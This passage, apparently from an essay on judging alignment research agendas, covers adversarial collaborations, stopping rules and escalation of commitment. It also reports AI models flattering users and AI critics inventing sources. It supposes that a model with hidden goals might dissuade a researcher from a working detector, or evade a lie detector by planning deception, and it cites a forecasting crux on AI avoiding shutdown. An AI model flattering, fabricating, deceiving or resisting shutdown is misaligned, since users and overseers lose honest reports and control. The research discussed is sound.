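Opponents can also design a test together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean for their views. The most prominent recent one tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory expected sustained, synchronised activity towards the back of the brain for as long as a person was aware of an image. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory expected brief bursts involving the front of the brain, both when the image appeared and when it vanished.

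The Cogitate Consortium (2025) ran the agreed tests on 256 people with three kinds of brain recording. Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. The researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain, and mostly didn't find the burst when the image vanished. Leading supporters of both theories continued to believe them. The experiment was still worth doing, because an onlooker with no theory to protect could see where each had failed, and neither side could claim afterwards to have expected the result.

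In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried the approach with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 per cent. They discussed the question for weeks and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point.

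Stubbornness could explain that, but so could a disagreement about how the world generally works, which no single result before 2030 would test. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving 30 per cent and the concerned group 40.

The lesson for a theory of change is to collaborate on the steps that an experiment can reach. The researcher and her former colleague disagree about whether planted goals are easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. They could agree on ten models in which another group believes that goals arose unplanted, and each say beforehand what every result would do to their estimates. There is a simple check on whether they are being honest. If she thinks success and failure are equally likely, and says that success would raise her 0.5 to 0.7, then failure has to lower it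 to 0.3, because

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

If the researcher says that failure would lower her estimate only to 0.45, she is planning to become more confident on average. She should either raise her estimate now or admit that the test would change it less than she claimed.

### AI models as critics

A researcher can ask an AI model to criticise her theory of change at any time and in private, but the model may tell her what she wants to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the models that gave them. The study concerned personal conflicts, so the figure may not carry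 over to research plans, but a researcher who likes her agenda is as poorly placed as those users to notice flattery.

She can test for it by giving the model her chain in two fresh conversations, presenting it once as her own work and once as a rival's. If the model estimates 5 per cent when the chain is presented as hers and 2 per cent when it is presented as a rival's, the difference has nothing to do with the agenda.

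Asking outright for criticism creates the opposite problem, since the reviewer may list faults even in sound work. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how the organization tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on six areas of its grantmaking, with instructions to produce 20 to 30 possible critiques and keep the best 15. A model with those instructions will find about 15 faults in anything, so the number of faults is no evidence that the research is weak, and readers have to judge each critique by its content.

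About 85 per cent of the AI models' criticisms were of no use, because they were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work or wouldn't have affected its conclusions. Some included invented details. One raised a reasonable worry, that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water, but cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that had never taken place. The models' estimates of how much a problem would matter also had no solid basis, which is a reason not to let a model supply the probabilities for the steps in a theory of change.

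However, the process took only about 75 minutes of human time per area, so if two or three critiques in 15 were useful, each useful one took around half an hour. The human red team spent some 40 person-weeks to find 14 issues, or nearly three person-weeks each. But those issues moved tens of millions of dollars, while GiveWell didn't expect the AI critiques to change much. The models helped most in areas that GiveWell's staff had studied least. On bed nets, which the staff knew thoroughly, the models rarely raised anything new.

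Those tests used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30 per cent of critiques were relevant. Phillips, who worked on the tests, expected that by the end of 2026 a first pass by an AI critic would almost always be worthwhile. GiveWell reported in an August 2026 podcast that an AI model could now catch errors in the organisation's cost-effectiveness calculations under human oversight, but had been less successful at criticising the organisation's research.

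Organising AI agents better may help as much as using better models. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes a system that split the job among several agents, one of which checked every citation. It reports that 28 of 31 critiques of the water programme survived, with no invented sources. But other AI agents decided which critiques survived, and the system's developer concedes that they may have been too lenient. Commenters asked whether the agents had seen GiveWell's published findings, and whether the gain came from using a different company's model. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which does better than the system it had described.

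An AI critic is a good way for the researcher to find objections she would be embarrassed to hear from a colleague, and is worth using before she takes up anyone's time. But she is trying to detect hidden goals in AI models, and a model with such goals might have a reason to talk her out of a method that worked. Even if she thinks this is unlikely, it makes sense to prefer critics from several developers and to check their arguments herself.

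### Critics who don't help

Friendly critics are the easiest to find. They share the researcher's training and assumptions, so they tend to miss the same things she does, and adding more of them hardly helps. If critics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five of them is worth only

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 1.5

independent critics, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. Two people from different fields whose errors were unrelated would be better than a roomful. They would also find it easier to be blunt, since they don't have to eat lunch with her.

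Some red-teaming is for show. A group invites criticism, publishes a reply and carries on as before. This can be worse than doing nothing, because a weak challenge gives people practice in defending their position, as Nemeth's devil's advocates did, and lets the group tell funders that its theory of change has survived review. An outsider can't conclude much from a lack of change, since the plan may have been good, but she can ask what the group expected to change. GiveWell, for example, published a forecast of how much money its red team would move and later reported how much did, which would be hard to do if the exercise were only for show.

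Critics with rival agendas are biased in the opposite direction from friends. They are motivated to look hard and often know exactly where the weak points are, but they gain if funding moves away from the agenda they criticise. The Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities of its own, published *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers*. Yet one of its points would raise the estimated effects of treating children for worms by 21 per cent, under an assumption that the institute calls a total guess.

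In that case, a third party has evaluated both sides. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) continued to rely on GiveWell but decided not to rely on the Happier Lives Institute yet, because of concerns about how reliable its process was rather than about the charities it recommends. That doesn't settle any of the dozen doubts, which have to be judged on their own arguments. A funder could commission the same kind of review for two alignment groups that keep criticising each other.

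An easier safeguard is to have the researcher's rival fill in the same table for his own agenda. If he gives developers a 0.25 chance of running her tool and a 0.6 chance of running his, he may have a good reason, such as a signed agreement with one of them. Otherwise, his 0.6 probably looks as inflated to her as her own estimate looked to him.

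## Stopping rules and independent decisions to continue

A researcher can agree with her critics and carry on anyway. *Inventor perseverance after being told to quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to stop. The advice was highly predictive of how inventions would fare, yet 29 per cent of the inventors kept spending money on theirs and 51 per cent kept spending time. Optimists spent 166 per cent more than pessimists after hearing the advice, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 spent another $10,000. In a separate thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza studied inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian agency and found that they discounted it more if they had put more time into the invention.

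Sunk costs may not explain all of this. Some inventions cost more to develop than others, so their inventors would spend more both before and after the advice. Some of the 51 per cent may also have enjoyed working on their inventions, which does no harm to anyone else, but enjoyment doesn't justify a researcher continuing to spend a grant.

Advice leaves the decision with the person most attached to the project. A researcher can change that by deciding in advance what would count as failure, or by letting someone else choose whether the work continues.

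### Proxy tasks and time limits

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted rules of this kind after its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team starts a focused project by choosing a proxy task, which must be one where success would make the researchers believe they had come closer to their real goal. The team's old measure, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, doesn't meet this requirement.

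Projects that begin from curiosity can start without a proxy task, but they have a time limit. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no early evidence that it is. Every few days the researchers ask what they have found and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. At the deadline they look for a proxy task on which their insights make a difference, ideally with the help of someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to continue, they set a second deadline, which they don't extend.

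The team bases these rules on its own experience, and nobody has compared groups that use them with groups that don't.

A proxy task can mislead people who try too hard to do well on it. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every lie from a model that plans its deception more carefully. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it if it does. This advice is sensible, but it also lets a disappointed researcher excuse a failure by deciding afterward that the proxy was a poor one, so she should have to raise that objection before she sees the result.

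The team also lets exploratory projects choose their proxy task after the insights are in. Suppose a researcher can think of ten tasks, and a worthless insight has a 10 per cent chance of seeming to help with each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one task works out is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so most worthless insights would survive. Repeating the successful task on a new model would catch most of these flukes.

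Two weeks is also too short for some research. Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and only sound approaches ever show promising signs. If a sound approach has a 30 per cent chance of showing one in any given week, two weeks without one should lower the researcher's probability that the approach is sound from 50 per cent to 33, and four weeks should lower it to 19. If the weekly chance is only 5 per cent, two weeks without a sign should lower it only to 47, which gives her little reason to stop. She would have to wait about 28 weeks for it to fall to 19. The team accepts that some areas, such as designing new model architectures, need longer limits, and that strict limits might make the field miss some breakthroughs, though it thinks researchers more often persist too long.

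Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, works more loosely. It follows its curiosity and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. DeepMind's team thinks the group's success justifies this approach but expects few readers to be in the same position. A researcher who wants looser rules will be tempted to believe she is one of the exceptions.

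A larger gap is that the rules only stop individual approaches, so an agenda needs its own stopping rule. When an approach fails, the team is happy for researchers to try another one on the same problem. A researcher could meet every two-week deadline for four years, drop a hundred approaches, and never ask whether the problem was worth solving.

### Targets set in advance

*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to stop putting money into a losing project. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets in advance and agree that missing them would lead to a change of policy, which is very close to a stopping rule. The other two were to make failure less threatening and to judge people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

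Targets probably help because they leave less room for interpretation. In a later experiment, people invested more money after bad news only when the news was ambiguous, and they escalated less when they had a standard to compare it with. Alignment researchers usually get ambiguous results, so they have more to gain from deciding early what would count as a bad result.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns entrepreneurs. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the entrepreneurs took a free course on the same tools, such as customer surveys and experiments. One group could use the tools however they liked. Instructors taught the other group to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive hypotheses from it, and use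 the tools to test them. Each instructor taught both groups. Research assistants then telephoned everyone about once a month, for up to 16 months in some of the trials.

During the study, 34 per cent of the firms closed their project. The training raised the chance of closing by 9.8 percentage points, and trained entrepreneurs closed about 2.7 weeks earlier. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change of direction, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, which reported only the first trial, suggested that the training leads to more changes of direction, but the three later trials didn't confirm that.

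Trained firms also earned about €7,000 more on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the 759 firms earned nearly €1.5 million, enough to raise the average of its group of about 380 firms by roughly €3,900.

A higher closure rate is good only if the entrepreneurs closed the right projects. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) examines whether they did, using the 382 entrepreneurs from two of the trials.

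| | Trained to test their theory | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the project within about 15 months | 45.3 per cent | 31.8 per cent |
| Closed projects that had received outside funding | 1.2 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Surviving projects that had received outside funding | 20.2 per cent | 9.9 per cent |

If the training had made entrepreneurs too critical, they should have closed better projects than the other group did. Coali and colleagues found no sign of this in the funding figures, but the percentages for closed projects correspond to only one funded project in each group. They also had two consultants score the original pitches without knowing which training each entrepreneur had received, and the projects closed by trained entrepreneurs scored no higher than those closed by the other group. But the scores were poor predictors of funding. Projects that later won funding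 averaged 40.4 out of 100 and the rest averaged 37.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

The follow-up five years later is more convincing. By then the gap in closures had disappeared, and the group with ordinary training had closed slightly more of its projects. Trained entrepreneurs had launched a larger share of their projects as ventures, and had come up with more new ideas since. It seems that the training mostly led people to close early what they would otherwise have closed late. (For the 100 entrepreneurs who didn't answer the follow-up call, Coali and colleagues relied on an online search, and a website can outlive a business.)

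The training changed people's beliefs as well as their decisions. Trained entrepreneurs had lowered their estimates of their projects' value by the eighth week, while the others' estimates stayed about the same until later. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more honest impact claims. But an entrepreneur can find out in a month whether customers want her product, whereas an alignment researcher can't test her detector on AI systems that don't exist yet. The trials also taught people to test theories but let them decide how to act on the results, so they support a binding rule only indirectly.

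### Handing over the decision

Someone else can also make the decision. If people escalate partly to justify their own earlier choices, as Staw argued in 1976, a new person should find it easier to stop. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Managers weren't more likely to leave after banks took these steps, so the results don't simply reflect banks sacking managers after discovering losses.

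But new managers also have an incentive to write off old loans, because their predecessors get the blame and the next few years look better by comparison. The study shows that new people treat old commitments differently, but it is less clear that their decisions are correct.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, had better evidence about accuracy. They studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new clients after about three years. Each month the officers rated every client's risk from 1 to 5. Near the end of an officer's second year with a client, clients rated 2 were no more likely to default than clients rated 1, once the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings. Near the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

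The three-year policy set the timing of the handover regardless of the client's condition, which makes it much easier to treat the handover as the cause. Computer-generated ratings based on the clients' accounts showed no such pattern. Officers who ended up keeping a client had also become more candid as the date approached, so expecting a successor was enough to make them more candid.

The reason is the effect on their careers. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year later managed about 15 per cent fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor faced no penalty for reporting bad news in the first six months.

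An alignment group could copy this by announcing that an outsider will reassess each agenda every third year and publish a separate estimate. A researcher who knows the date has a reason to report failed replications before the reviewer finds them. The loan officers, however, seem to have been hiding problems they knew about. A researcher who has sincerely talked herself into a high estimate isn't hiding anything, so expecting a review may correct her estimate less than the review itself would. Lending also differs in that clients eventually default or repay, which shows whose estimate was right.

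Direct tests of giving the decision to someone new have had mixed results. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested Staw and Ross's advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for having one person start a project and another review it later. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) tested the same idea in a replication that FORRT classes as mixed.

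Much may depend on who takes over the decision. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which a new decision-maker escalated less, but argues that newcomers who feel a personal connection to their predecessor can take on the predecessor's commitment. The experiments on preference by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also suggest that a newcomer who already likes an agenda would be no quicker to stop it. Handing the decision from an agenda's founder to her former student would therefore change little.

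Rivals and people who once turned the agenda down aren't suitable either, because they underrate it on average. The best person to decide whether to continue is probably a competent researcher from another area who never had to choose whether to work on it. She will know less about the work, so the founder, and perhaps a critic, should present the evidence to her.

### Answering for the decision

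If nobody suitable can take over the decision, the researcher can at least be required to explain her reasoning to somebody. Simonson and Staw's third technique was to hold people accountable for how they reached a decision. This became standard advice, but the effect hasn't replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. Neither experiment tested minimum targets, so the failure doesn't count directly against stopping rules, but it is a reason to be less sure of Simonson and Staw's 1992 study in general.

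In their 2003 review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded, much as they had in a 1999 review, that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly special conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they have to answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they can't guess. People tend to repeat the audience's views if they know them, and to look for justifications if they have already committed themselves.

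An alignment researcher's usual audiences are poorly suited to checking her judgment. She reports to a funder who chose the agenda and to colleagues who work on it, after years of commitment, and she knows what they would all like to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led real advertising agency staff to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Another progress report to the same funder could therefore make things worse.

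The choice between judging process and judging outcomes also looks less simple outside the laboratory. In a long forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people held accountable for their process shared knowledge more effectively, but those held accountable for both process and results made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for process alone. Nobody can hold a researcher accountable for how much risk she removed, but a reviewer can score her on smaller forecasts, such as how many models her method will flag by September, and ask how she arrived at them.

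### A rule for the hidden-goals agenda

The researcher trying to detect hidden goals in AI models could write a rule like this one. It uses the test she and her former colleague might design, on models whose goals nobody planted.

| Part of the rule | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Observation | The method flags at least seven of ten models in which another group has found an unplanted goal, and wrongly flags no more than two of ten models that the group believes are clean |
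| Date | 30 September 2027 |
| Who decides | The head of another team, who has never worked on the agenda or turned it down |
| If the method falls short | Work on the agenda ends, unless the decision-maker would start it today on the same evidence |
| Extension | One, of three months, and only if the other group delivers the models late |
| Staff | Everyone keeps their salary for six months while moving to another project, and spends the first month publishing the result and the code |

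The limit on false alarms is necessary because a method that flagged every model would otherwise pass. The clause about starting today allows for surprises, such as a flaw in the test, but people who want to continue must make the case for it. Without this clause, the rule might be so harsh that everyone would ignore it.

The terms for staff are based on Simonson and Staw's finding that people stop more readily when failure threatens them less. They may not work, since Dunegan and colleagues found no support for a similar idea in the organisation they studied. But if two junior researchers will lose their jobs when a test fails, they have a strong reason to find fault with the test, and six months' salary costs little compared with another four years of work on a failed agenda.

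The choice of seven determines how often the rule makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a method worth keeping would find 80 per cent of unplanted goals and one worth dropping would find 40 per cent. Ignoring false alarms, the chances are as follows.

| Models the method must flag | Chance of dropping the good method | Chance of keeping the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 3 per cent | 17 per cent |
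| 7 of 10 | 12 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 8 of 10 | 32 per cent | 1 per cent |

If good and bad methods are equally likely and the two mistakes are equally bad, seven is the best threshold because its two error rates have the lowest sum. If dropping a good method is five times as bad as keeping a bad one, six is better. Only a larger test could reduce both error rates at once, and there may be few other models suitable for testing.

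Whether it is worse to stop too early or too late depends on who else is working on the problem. If four groups are trying to detect hidden goals, the field loses little when one stops too early, particularly if that group publishes its code. If a researcher leads the only group, a mistaken stop could end the line of research, so she should require less evidence to continue. Stopping too late uses up years that her team could have spent on other work, and other people's time as well if her continued confidence attracts students and money. An early stop is easier to reverse in principle, because somebody can pick up the code again, but the team will have scattered within a year or so.

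The entrepreneurs' results suggest that people who close projects sooner mostly lose ones that would have closed anyway. This is some reason to worry less about stopping early, but a weaker one in research, where a few rare successes may account for most of the value. A sample of 382 small Italian projects could easily include no such success.

A researcher has to choose the threshold for continuing her agenda before she runs the test, while she still doesn't know which number would let it continue. If she waits until her method has flagged six models, she will probably find good arguments for setting the threshold at six.

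Passing would also settle only part of her theory of change. Her critics doubted the later steps most, so she needs a second rule for those. For example, it could require that at least one leading developer has run the tool on an unreleased model by the end of 2028.
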